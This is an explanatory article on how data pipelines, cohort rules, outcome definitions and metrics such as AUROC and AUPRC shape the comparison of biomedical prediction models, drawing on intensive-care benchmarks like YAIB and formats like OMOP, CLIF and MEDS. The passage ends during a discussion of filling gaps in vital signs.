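# Standardised preprocessing and metrics for comparing machine-learning models in biomedicine

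## What a benchmark score measures

A biomedical prediction model is a program that uses existing data to estimate something unknown about a patient, a tissue sample or a cell. Its developers fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know (training), then run it on cases they held back. A score is a single number for how well the predictions on those held-back cases match the actual outcomes. A benchmark is a fixed task, with its own data and scoring rules, that researchers use to rank several models.

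Predicting death in intensive care is a common task of this kind. A model uses the first day or so of a patient's recorded heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the chance that the patient will die. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) reduced each hospital admission to seven vital signs over 24 hours, a grid of 168 numbers, and used it to predict whether the patient died before leaving hospital. About one in ten did.

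Cancer researchers try to predict how a cell line responds to a drug. A cell line is a population of cells, here tumour cells, that laboratories keep growing in culture. Technicians expose it to rising doses, measure how many cells survive, and fit a curve through the results. They then summarise the curve as one number, often the IC50 (the concentration that halves survival) or the area under the curve. Papers in this field abbreviate that area to "AUC", but it is different from the AUROC described below. The model predicts the summary number from a description of the cell line, usually the activity of its genes, and often a description of the drug's chemistry.

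In the last example, biologists silence a gene in living cells and measure how the activity of all the others changes. The Perturb-seq method does this for many genes in one experiment and measures each cell separately. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a neural network that predicts these changes, and tested it on genes whose data its developers had withheld from training. The tests used two Perturb-seq screens with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations, each covering more than 170,000 cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, scored GEARS and other models by the distance between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes, calculated as the square root of the summed squared errors.

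### The parts of a pipeline

A pipeline is everything that turns raw data into a reported score. Intensive care shows how many decisions that involves. Mesinovic and Zhu (2025), in *SurvBench*, published an open-source tool that prepares hospital records for models of survival time. Its settings for MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, fill in most of the steps:

1. **Sample selection.** The tool keeps adults who stayed in intensive care for at least 24 hours. Rules of this kind make up the cohort definition.
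2. **Outcome.** A death counts if it happened in the intensive care unit and within 240 hours of arrival.
3. **Split.** 70% of the data go to training, 10% to validation and 20% to the final test. All stays of one patient go to the same part. Otherwise a model could train on a patient and then face the same patient in the test, which is one form of data leakage: information from the test data reaches the model and inflates its score.
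4. **Preprocessing.** The tool converts units, averages measurements within time windows, carries the last known value forward across gaps, and fills what is still missing with the average of the training patients.
5. **Model, training and tuning.** Developers fit the model and search for good hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that they choose and the model does not learn.
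6. **Metric.** A formula turns the predictions on the test patients into one number.

Drug response prediction follows much the same sequence. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues, 2026) divides it into data preparation, preprocessing, training, inference (computing predictions for held-out data) and evaluation.

A score of 0.85 for model A is therefore the output of all six steps. It can change even when the model's code does not, as Subedar and colleagues found when they varied only the rules for filtering intensive care records.

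### Reading the scores

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave it unchanged (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

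AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of dying patients whom the model flags. The AUPRC expected by chance equals the share of positive cases, so an AUPRC means little unless that share is also reported. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* works through two cases, in which chance is 0.5 when the two groups are equal in size and about 0.09 when there are ten negative cases for every positive one. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction*, about 21% of slides were positive for the tumour marker HER2. Models that looked for HER2 in microscope images reached an AUPRC of 0.41 to 0.45, a modest gain over chance, and an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74. A cohort rule that changes the death rate also changes the AUPRC, even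 for a model that performs no better than chance.

R² applies when the outcome is a quantity, such as an IC50. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared differences between the true values and their average. Perfect predictions give 1. According to the documentation for *r2_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, a model that always predicts the average scores 0 and a worse one scores below 0.

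Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a 20% predicted risk of death, about 20 should die. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

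### How the better model can lose

Suppose two research groups each publish a model that predicts death in intensive care. All numbers in this example are invented. P and Q are two versions of everything in the pipeline except the model.

| AUROC (invented) | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Model B scores 0.02 higher than model A with either preprocessing method, and method Q adds 0.05 over method P for both models. One group reports A with Q (0.85), and another reports B with P (0.82). A reader comparing the two papers will conclude that A is better by 0.03, because the gain from Q is larger than the difference between the models.

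A reader who has only the two published numbers cannot work this out. If P and Q were equivalent, 0.85 and 0.82 would mean what they seem to mean, and A really would be the better model. The empty cells of the table decide the matter, and somebody has to run the models to fill them. (The example is also kind in one respect, since Q helps both models equally. Some preprocessing may suit one model more than another, and then the winner itself can depend on the column.)

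Some published work acknowledges that its scores are hard to compare with earlier results. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) presents a model for 18 intensive care prediction tasks and sets its results beside scores copied from earlier papers. It says that direct comparison is infeasible because those papers differ in cohort, variables and length of input window, and it offers the scores only as context. Such a table can't rank the models. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports models that did worse than those of similar studies at predicting death, particularly on AUPRC. The paper mentions differences in preprocessing and cohort definitions, and its decision not to use performance-boosting tricks such as repeating the rare cases in training. Any of these might explain the gap, or the models might be weaker. In cancer research, the IMPROVE project, a US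 programme for evaluating drug response models, cites differing choices of normalisation, encoding and filtering as reasons why new results are hard to compare with old ones.

Filling the empty cells requires the other group's data and code. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024 and estimated that 74% used private data or did not share code. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the search relied on keywords. When the researchers read 30 of the papers, they found that half used public data, while the keywords had found a third. Even so, for a large part of this literature, other groups cannot rerun the models under their own pipelines.

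### Why biomedical data invite the confusion

Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, contrast their field with image recognition, where the shared ImageNet collection of labelled photographs gave everyone a common test. Research groups crop and resize photographs in different ways, so preprocessing can affect image benchmarks too, but groups using ImageNet don't have to decide which photographs to include or how to label them.

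Users of hospital records have to make the same kind of decisions. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, note that hospitals typically keep their data in archives that were not intended for research. MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, contains a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats per minute, according to Subedar and colleagues. An error like that is easy to remove. Gaps are harder to handle because staff measure what they think a patient needs. A gap may mean that the patient was stable or in the operating theatre, so a researcher who drops patchy records may be excluding a particular kind of patient.

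Laboratory data also depend on the methods of the laboratory that produced them. One large drug screen, GDSC1, measured cell survival with a fluorescent dye, while others measured ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Even after Bernett and colleagues reprocessed the measurements from several screens uniformly, models trained on one screen did much worse on the others.

Researchers must also construct the outcome that a model predicts. Suppose a patient leaves intensive care alive and dies on an ordinary ward two days later. Subedar and colleagues count this as a death because their label covers the whole hospital stay. SurvBench treats the patient as censored on leaving intensive care, meaning that observation ended without the event. Both tasks are called mortality prediction. In drug response, some groups rescale the logarithm of the IC50, while others sort responses into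 "sensitive" and "resistant", often at a threshold that Bernett and colleagues describe as subjective. Errors on these different scales are not directly comparable.

Biomedical samples also tend to be related. CTRPv2, a large drug screen, holds about 400,000 dose–response curves, but they come from only 886 cell lines and 545 drugs, so a random split will put the same cell line in both training and test data. Other datasets include repeat hospital visits by the same patient, or many cells with the same gene silenced. Samples can also be related through the hospital they come from, and Wu and colleagues cite work in which models trained on medical images from several hospital systems learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Researchers therefore have to choose how to split the data, and two careful groups can choose differently.

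### What a comparison can answer

People who compare models may want to know which architecture is better. An architecture is the design of the model itself, such as a neural network of a certain shape or a collection of decision trees. To compare architectures, they have to keep the rest of the pipeline the same and read down one column of the invented table. Method developers usually care about this comparison because they want to know which ideas to build on.

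A hospital choosing software has less reason to care whether a system predicts well because of its network or because its makers handled missing values cleverly. It wants to know which complete pipeline is better, so each team may prepare the data as it likes, provided all teams use the same raw records, test patients, outcome and metric. The comparison above was misleading about architectures, but if P and Q differed only in preprocessing and training, it correctly shows that the pipeline combining A with Q beat the one combining B with P.

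Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination (the ability to rank, which AUROC measures) and good calibration do not by themselves justify using a model for decisions. They recommend net benefit, which is the proportion of true positives minus a weighted proportion of false positives. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish comparing methods, when the costs of false alarms and missed cases are typically unknown, from deploying a model, when someone can estimate them.

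ADNEX shows why net benefit matters. If surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour they treat properly, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. With 414 true and 164 false positives among the 894 women, the model's net benefit is 0.44, compared with 0.43 for extensive surgery on everyone. The model was therefore useful at that threshold, but nobody could have guessed the margin from its AUROC of 0.91 and poor calibration. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, says that a model with a high AUROC, poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for the clinic.

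Most published comparisons are presented as showing which architecture is better. The invented table suggests that researchers need shared data formats, preprocessing, training code and metrics before they can learn this. Bernett and colleagues take a similar position on drug response, calling a benchmark with uniformly processed data "a prerequisite for progress".

The thesis may be too strong as stated. If two models' scores differ by 0.30 and no plausible change of pipeline moves a score by more than 0.05, the models can still be ranked even if their pipelines differ somewhat. How much standardisation a field needs depends on how large its pipeline effects are relative to the gaps between its models' scores. A shared pipeline could also make some comparisons unfair, though consistent, if it happened to suit one architecture.

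## Shared formats and cohort definitions for patient records

Intensive care is a good field for comparing the size of pipeline effects with the differences between models, because several hospitals have opened their records to researchers. Running one model on records from two of these hospitals requires standardising the records first, which takes more work than it seems.

### One blood test in four databases

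Take creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. A rising level is a standard sign of kidney damage. Van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, list where four public databases keep it:

| Database | Source | Table | Label for creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | one hospital in Boston | labevents | item 50912 |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | lab | the word "creatinine" |
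| HiRID | Bern University Hospital | observations | variable 20000600 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam University Medical Center | numericitems | items 6836, 9941 and 14216 |

A program that looks for only one of the three Amsterdam numbers will miss some of the tests. Units also differ, since Dutch laboratories usually report creatinine in micromoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre. One milligram per decilitre equals 88.4 micromoles per litre, so a Dutch result of 97 and a Boston result of 1.1 are nearly the same concentration. A model that receives both numbers unconverted will treat the Dutch patient as an extreme case.

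The databases also record time differently. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2023) note in *ricu* that HiRID and MIMIC-III store dates and clock times, shifted at random to protect patients' privacy, while eICU and the Amsterdam database record time since admission. Some MIMIC-III tables link results to the patient's intensive care stay and others to the hospital stay.

Their software, ricu, is a package for the programming language R that handles these differences through a dictionary of 119 clinical concepts. Each entry gives the concept's unit, often a plausible range, and its location in each database. The range for heart rate is 0 to 300 beats per minute, so ricu would drop the MIMIC-III reading of 9,999,999. A researcher who asks for creatinine gets the same kind of table from every database, with a patient identifier, the number of hours since admission to intensive care, and a value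 in milligrams per decilitre.

Even this simple table depends on choices about how to combine readings. Amsterdam recorded heart rate about once a minute and Boston about once an hour, so ricu groups readings into time steps and by default keeps the median of each. The median suits heart rate, but it would understate the insulin dose whenever a nurse gave two injections within one step, and Bennett and colleagues show users how to switch to a sum.

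### OMOP, CLIF and MEDS

Hospitals and research networks were working on common formats long before machine learning researchers needed them. The best known is the common data model of the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), which has about 40 tables with 400 fields in total, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*. OMOP also has a vocabulary that gives each clinical concept its own number, and ricu uses those numbers for most of its concepts.

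The vocabulary is very fine-grained. Potassium in venous blood has one number (3041354) and potassium in arterial blood another (3043409). FinnGen, a Finnish project that links genetic and health data, groups the venous concept with five other potassium concepts. Researchers still have to decide which of them count as "the patient's potassium". For a study of children with kidney disease, PEDSnet's *Serum Potassium, Lab Results* (2022) includes every test on serum, plasma or whole blood and excludes urine. That is sensible, but another group could reasonably include only serum and plasma.

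OMOP covers the whole of medicine, but intensive care researchers have found that it lacks some of the detail they need. Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2024) report in *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* that hospitals often leave out ventilator settings when they convert their records to OMOP. Their own format has 23 tables, including separate ones for breathing support, continuous medication and dialysis. For many entries, CLIF stores both the hospital's original name and an agreed term. For example, lab_name might hold "UCM_LAB HEMOGLOBIN - AUTOMATED" while lab_category holds "Hemoglobin". Clinicians and data scientists at each site do the mapping, and others can check it against the original name.

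The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), which Arnrich, Choi and colleagues, in *Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*, introduced in 2024, goes the other way and asks for as little as possible. A record is a list of events. Each event needs a subject (normally the patient), a time and a code, and it may also carry a numeric value or some text. The MEDS documentation, *Medical Event Data Standard*, prints rows like these from MIMIC-IV:

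| subject_id | time | code | numeric_value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345678 | | GENDER//M | |
| 12345678 | 2138-01-01 00:00 | MEDS_BIRTH | |
| 12345678 | 2178-02-12 11:38 | LAB//51237//UNK | 1.4 |

Sex has no time because it is not an event. The years are in the future because MIMIC-IV shifts its dates. The laboratory code combines the hospital's own item number with the unit of measurement, which is unknown here. A creatinine result from the same hospital would have 50912 in the middle of its code, and one from Amsterdam would probably have 6836, 9941 or 14216.

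MEDS therefore does not settle whether two codes mean the same test. It recommends common codes for birth and death and deliberately lets each hospital use its own vocabulary for everything else. Its fundamental goal is to move training algorithms between datasets without friction, according to slides from a talk about MEDS published by OHDSI (2026), the community behind OMOP. Each hospital runs the shared code on its own records to train its own model. Matthew McDermott, who leads the project, said in Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research* that researchers can often skip the harder job of agreeing on a clinical vocabulary.

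In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained on one hospital's codes cannot move to another until someone matches the vocabularies. They converted three sets of hospital records to MEDS and still trained a separate model on each. CLIF and ricu match the vocabularies in advance, but they cover only what their developers have mapped so far.

These formats have spread, though Wu and colleagues judged in their review that adoption of OMOP and MEDS was still incomplete. By May 2026, Columbia DBMI counted 21 institutions in 12 countries using MEDS, and 27 papers and preprints that relied on it.

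### Which patients, which outcome, which hours

None of the four formats specifies which patients to include in a study. OMOP has good tools for finding a group of patients, but its users write the selection rules themselves. In CLIF, the rules go in a separate script, and they can differ even between studies that use the format correctly. Rojas and colleagues included adults who reached intensive care within 48 hours of entering hospital and stayed there for at least 24 hours. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, included each patient's first hospital admission if it lasted more than 24 hours and the patient was transferred to intensive care within the first 24. A patient transferred between 24 and 48 hours after admission could be in the Rojas study but not in Burkhart's.

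The shared formats also leave outcome definitions open, although ricu goes further than the others by including 19 outcome concepts. Even death, seemingly the simplest outcome, can need a new definition. ricu's concept covers death in hospital, which some databases don't record, so Van de Water and colleagues wrote their own definition of death in intensive care. In the Amsterdam data, they looked for the discharge destination "Overleden", Dutch for "passed away". HiRID has a status of "dead" but no time of death, so they used the time of the patient's last recorded heart rate or blood pressure. MIMIC-IV only flags that a patient died somewhere in the hospital, so they had to check whether the last ward was intensive care.

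Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is much harder to define consistently. Bennett and colleagues compared four published studies that used the same official criteria, Sepsis-3, and reported that 11.3%, 23.9%, 25.4% and 49.1% of their MIMIC-III patients had sepsis. Some of the spread comes from the choice of patients, but Bennett and colleagues argue that differences in how each group programmed the criteria must also contribute a good deal.

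Researchers must also choose a time window. A sample of ricu output shows a patient's lactate (a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen) measured 58 hours and 10 hours before the start of intensive care and again on arrival, and the researcher decides whether a model may use the two earlier values. The choice of window also changes how common an outcome is. Burkhart and colleagues defined hyperkalaemia, a dangerous excess of potassium, as a level of 6.5 milliequivalents per litre or more. About 4.0% of patients reached that level at some point, but only 1.5% of those who had not reached it in the first 24 hours did so later. For low blood pressure, the two figures were 66.8% and 17.4%.

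In MEDS, one file lists the prediction time and correct answer for each subject, and another assigns each subject to the training, tuning or held-out set. These files make such choices easy to share but don't ensure that the choices are good. In some datasets, including eICU, a MEDS subject can be one hospital admission rather than one person, so splitting by subject doesn't guarantee that all of a person's admissions end up in the same set.

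### The first attempts at a common test

Researchers knew by 2017 that these choices made mortality studies hard to compare. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) examined 28 published studies that had predicted death from MIMIC records. They tried to rebuild the patient group for each of the studies' 38 experiments from its written description. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest difference was 11,767 patients. They also trained logistic regression and gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees) on a simple set of measurements from the rebuilt groups, to compare the published scores with those of plain methods on roughly the same patients.

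A mismatch does not prove that the original study was wrong, because the people rebuilding a cohort can also misread a rule, and the three researchers said they could not guarantee an exact reproduction. Whoever made the error, nobody can compare a study's score with another's if experts who know the database cannot work out which patients the study used.

One remedy was to publish the cohort, tasks and code together. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues did this for MIMIC-III in 2019, with 17 clinical variables and four prediction tasks: death in hospital, sudden deterioration, length of stay and diagnoses. In 2021, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues released the HiRID-ICU-Benchmark for the Swiss data, with tasks that included predicting circulatory and respiratory failure. Groups that use the same benchmark unchanged can compare their scores directly, which was not possible with the 28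 earlier studies.

But each benchmark worked on one database. Van de Water and colleagues complain that the data extraction and task definitions are embedded deep in the code, often with little documentation, so adding a hospital or changing a task means rewriting parts of it. They suspect that MIMIC-III's convenience was self-reinforcing, with researchers choosing it because others had. As a result, much of the field tested its ideas on patients from a single American hospital.

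### Yet Another ICU Benchmark

Van de Water and colleagues built Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB) to work across databases. Version III and version IV of MIMIC, eICU, HiRID and the Amsterdam data together hold 334,812 intensive care stays. An experiment has four steps:

1. **Define the clinical concepts.** YAIB uses ricu to turn raw entries into concepts with common names, units and time scales.
2. **Choose the patients and the task.** A script applies the exclusion rules and reports how many stays each rule removes.
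3. **Preprocess.** YAIB scales the values, marks which ones are missing, and fills the gaps by the same two rules as SurvBench.
4. **Train and evaluate.** YAIB tunes each model, trains it and computes the scores.

Users can replace any step. The default experiments use 52 inputs: age, sex, height and weight, plus 48 measurements that change over time. They exclude children, stays shorter than six hours, and stays with very few measurements or a gap of more than 12 hours between measurements.

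Clinicians helped choose five tasks. A model predicts death in intensive care once, from the first 24 hours of data, and estimates kidney function once, as the median creatinine on the second day. Every hour, it predicts whether acute kidney injury is about to begin, whether sepsis is about to begin, and how much longer the patient will stay.

Both kidney tasks use creatinine. The criteria for acute kidney injury include a creatinine at least 1.5 times the patient's lowest value of the past seven days, or a rise of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours. Low urine output for the patient's weight also counts, and Van de Water and colleagues assumed 75 kilograms where the weight was missing. An error in mapping creatinine would therefore corrupt both the model's input and the label it should predict.

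They compared six kinds of model. The simplest was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. To predict quantities, they replaced it with elastic net, a similar method. The second was LightGBM, a widely used form of gradient boosting. The other four were neural networks that process measurements in time order. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) update an internal summary hour by hour. The temporal convolutional network scans for patterns over time, and the transformer weighs all hours against one another.

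The same search program tuned every model, trying 50 combinations of settings for each simple model and 30 for each neural network. To save computing time, it judged the settings on only three of the five data folds for simple models and two for neural networks. The final scores average five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once per round as the test set. YAIB prints AUROC multiplied by 100, so 84.8 means 0.848, and a "point" below is 0.01.

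### Six hours in the mortality rule

Van de Water and colleagues first ran the mortality task on HiRID with a rule that left out every stay shorter than 30 hours. Then they lowered the limit to 24 hours, as in the HiRID-ICU-Benchmark, and set both results beside the scores that Yèche and colleagues had published:

| AUROC × 100, death in intensive care, HiRID | Stays of 30 h or more | Stays of 24 h or more | HiRID-ICU-Benchmark |
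|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| LightGBM | 84.5 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| GRU | 84.8 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 84.6 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Transformer | 84.9 | 88.2 | 90.8 |

Changing the rule raised the GRU's score by 3.4 points. Under either YAIB rule, the five models score within about one point of each other. Logistic regression with the 24-hour rule beats the best neural network with the 30-hour rule by more than two points, so a paper reporting the first result would seem to have a better model than a paper reporting the second.

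This is because the model makes its prediction at hour 24. Some patients in the 24-hour group die at hour 25 or 26, and their measurements are already very poor when the model makes its prediction. Others move to an ordinary ward an hour later and are visibly well. Both outcomes are easy to predict. Van de Water and colleagues call this causal leakage. It adds easy cases to the test but, unlike the data leakage described earlier, passes no information from test patients to training patients.

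The case for the 30-hour rule is less clear. A doctor at hour 24 doesn't know who will still be in the unit at hour 30, so a hospital could not use the rule to choose which patients the model should score. The 30-hour score measures how well a model does on the harder patients, while the 24-hour score is closer to what a hospital would see on everyone still present after a day. Both are reasonable to report, as long as nobody compares one with the other.

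The GRU's AUROC of 88.2 is still 1.8 points below the 90.0 in the earlier benchmark. Van de Water and colleagues think that the earlier benchmark's extra inputs, above all the drugs that patients received, probably explain this gap, though they did not test this by adding the drugs. They also write that the exclusion rule accounts for half of the total difference, which is a rough average. For the GRU, the rule explains about two thirds of the gap in AUROC but only a third of the gap in AUPRC. The new rule raised the GRU's AUPRC from 39.4 to 46.1, compared with 60.3 in the earlier benchmark.

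The AUPRC ranking of LightGBM and logistic regression also reverses between two pipelines, even though both use patients from the same hospital and a task with the same name. LightGBM scored higher in YAIB with the 24-hour rule (47.7 versus 43.1), while logistic regression scored higher in the HiRID-ICU-Benchmark (58.1 versus 54.6).

### Three definitions of sepsis

For sepsis the researchers changed the outcome. They used MIMIC-IV and compared LightGBM with the GRU under three definitions from the literature:

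| Definition | Stays with sepsis | LightGBM AUROC | GRU AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAIB's default, adapted from Seymour and colleagues (2016) | 5.6% | 75.9 | 79.2 | 3.3 |
| Moor and colleagues (2021) | 16.7% | 72.4 | 80.9 | 8.5 |
| Calvert and colleagues (2016) | 3.7% | 62.2 | 89.2 | 27.0 |

The first two definitions both follow Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection together with organ failure. YAIB's version adds that the patient must have received antibiotics continuously for at least three days, to rule out antibiotics given as a precaution. This condition helps explain why the share of stays with sepsis is a third as large with it. It also lowered the GRU's AUPRC from 17.7 to 6.1, as expected when positive cases become rarer. Calvert's definition adapts the older Sepsis-2 criteria.

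The GRU outperformed LightGBM under all three definitions, but its margin differed each time, so the choice of definition affects whether the neural network is worth the extra effort. Van de Water and colleagues remark that Calvert's definition led to a notably higher AUROC. This is true of the GRU, but LightGBM lost almost 14 points compared with the default, so a definition can evidently make the task easier for one model and harder for another.

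The exact sizes of these gaps are not reliable, because the experiment covers only one database and two models. In the paper's main results, the two models score 77.5 and 83.6 on MIMIC-IV with the default definition, which makes the smallest gap six points instead of three.

Even under a shared definition, sepsis labels from Bern and Boston differ slightly. Sepsis-3 defines a suspected infection by antibiotics and a laboratory culture of body fluids taken around the same time. HiRID, the Bern database, has no culture results, and those in eICU are unreliable, so Van de Water and colleagues relied on antibiotics alone in both databases.

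### Summaries for the simple models

Logistic regression and LightGBM cannot take a sequence of hourly values as input, so YAIB gives them each measurement's minimum, maximum, mean and count so far. To see how much these summaries matter, the researchers repeated the mortality task without them.

On MIMIC-IV, removing four simple summaries from the inputs lowered logistic regression from 86.1 to 80.2 and LightGBM from 87.7 to 85.9. The GRU, which never used the summaries, scored 87.6, so its advantage over logistic regression was 7.4 points on plain inputs but only 1.5 points when logistic regression had the summaries. The effect also depends on the hospital. In the Amsterdam data, logistic regression lost only 1.5 points without the summaries. Leaving out age, sex, height and weight had a much smaller effect, lowering the transformer's score by half a point or less in each database.

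### Where the model matters more

In their abstract, Van de Water and colleagues conclude that the dataset, the cohort definition and the preprocessing have a major effect on performance, "often more so than model class". Their own results for acute kidney injury show why they needed the word "often":

| AUROC × 100, acute kidney injury | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
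| Logistic regression | 85.5 | 79.6 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| LightGBM | 85.8 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| GRU | 90.6 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

For kidney injury in eICU, the GRU's AUROC is 18 points higher than logistic regression's, and its AUPRC is more than twice as high (72.2 against 32.2). For mortality in the same database, the two models are 1.2 points apart. The GRU has the best score for kidney injury in all four databases, so the result is not specific to one hospital system. The 18-point lead is also larger than any change in a single model's AUROC when the researchers changed the mortality rule, the sepsis definition or the input summaries.

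The GRU's lead over logistic regression may not be due to model class alone. The GRU received the full sequence while logistic regression received summaries, so part of the lead may come from the inputs. Kidney injury is defined by a rise in creatinine, and a minimum and a maximum do not show whether creatinine is rising or falling. The size of the pipeline effect on this task is also unknown because nobody varied the definition of kidney injury. In the sepsis experiment, a new definition widened the gap between two models by more than 20 points.

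The other kidney task, predicting the next day's creatinine, gave the opposite result. In the Amsterdam data, elastic net had the smallest average error, 0.24 milligrams per decilitre, ahead of every neural network. In HiRID, the temporal convolutional network had the smallest error, at 0.23. How much the choice of model matters seems to depend on the task.

### Moving a model between hospitals

Common concepts also make it possible to train a model on one dataset and test it on another. A GRU trained to predict death from MIMIC-IV scored 87.6 on new patients from MIMIC-IV, 81.7 on eICU, 81.6 on the Amsterdam data and 78.5 on HiRID. A model trained on eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, transferred better, scoring 86.0 on MIMIC-IV. After retraining on some HiRID patients, the eICU model beat a model trained only on those patients, especially when there were fewer than 4,000 of them.

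CLIF's users found similar losses, even though experts at each site had mapped the records. Rojas and colleagues trained LightGBM at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and sent it to seven other health systems, where its AUROC for death in hospital ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, compared with 0.81 at Rush. Burkhart and colleagues found that LightGBM's score fell by 0.079 on average when it moved to another health system, while the score of a transformer that had first learned to predict the next event in a record fell by 0.025. A shared format removes differences in how hospitals record data, but not differences in their patients and habits of care, so a drop in the score may reflect either those remaining differences or mistakes in the mapping.

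### Fixed tests and adjustable ones

Van de Water and colleagues made YAIB flexible, though they acknowledge that a fixed benchmark used in every paper would let readers compare scores across papers. Researchers usually want to adapt the task, for instance to make it more realistic for a clinic, and small changes are enough to make results incomparable, as the six hours in the mortality rule showed. Van de Water and colleagues would rather people made such changes in shared code than in private scripts. They ask users to publish their concept dictionary, cohort code and settings, and they advise readers to compare absolute scores only within one paper or between papers with the same task setup.

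That is a reasonable trade-off for someone running new experiments, because the framework makes it easy to rerun an old model under a new rule. It helps less when a reader has only two published numbers from two modified versions of YAIB, which is the same problem as in the previous section's invented example.

Van de Water and Bert Arnrich used the framework in 2023 to compare methods for filling gaps in vital signs, and another user added the temporal fusion transformer, a forecasting network. The team has connected a database of 27,000 admissions from Salzburg to ricu. Van de Water and Patrick Rockenschaub, the last author of the YAIB paper, have since joined the MEDS project and co-written its 2026 review.

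MEDS has its own benchmark, MEDS-DEV, which is meant to share task definitions without sharing data. The MEDS guide to MEDS-DEV describes a public collection of task files, each defining a task in general terms, such as an outcome, a starting point and a time limit. Chandak and colleagues define tasks in a similar way. They express death in hospital as the event "death" between now and discharge, and readmission as the event "admission" within 30 days of discharge, provided the patient did not die first.

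People with access to a dataset then extract the task, train the submitted models on their own records and send back the scores. Developers can submit a model before it has run on every dataset and task, so the table of datasets, tasks and models starts with many empty cells, which the organisers hope contributors will fill. For now MEDS-DEV accepts only yes-or-no outcomes and uses AUROC as its main metric, and the results are not final, according to MEDS's *benchmark* page.

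For each dataset, someone still has to write a second file that lists which codes stand for each event in the general task file. For a task about high potassium, one hospital's list of potassium codes might include arterial samples while another's leaves them out. Both hospitals would then run the same task file and report scores under the same name, but they would count slightly different patients as positive.

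## How raw values become model inputs

Even after two hospitals agree on which of their records count as heart rate, which patients to study and which outcome to predict, their data still need preprocessing before a model can use them. Nurses and monitors record values at irregular times and leave gaps, while most models take either a complete grid of numbers or a sequence of symbols as input. Nearly every preprocessing step discards some information or adds an assumption.

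### Six hours of vital signs

These are the first six hours of an invented patient's stay in intensive care. Systolic pressure is the peak pressure in the arteries at each heartbeat.

| Hour | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88, 92 | 122 |
| 1 | 94 | none |
| 2 | 96, 128, 100 | none |
| 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 110 | 98 |
| 5 | 112 | 94 |

Resampling puts the readings on an even grid, here one value per hour. SurvBench takes the mean of each hour's readings and ricu takes the median by default, so for hour 2 they would give heart rates of 108 and 100 respectively. The reading of 128 in that hour may have come from a loose electrode or a short burst of fast rhythm, and neither resampled value shows that it occurred.

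The next step is to fill the gaps. There are two common ways to do this for the blood pressure:

| Hour | Measured | Carried forward | Interpolated | Measured? | Scaled (carried forward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 122 | 122 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | none | 122 | 116 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | none | 122 | 110 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | none | 122 | 104 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 1 | −1.3 |

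Carrying the last value forward assumes that the pressure stayed at 122 until the next measurement, while interpolation assumes that it fell in a straight line. Interpolation fills hours 1 to 3 using the reading from hour 4, which no doctor could have had at the time, although the straight line looks more natural.

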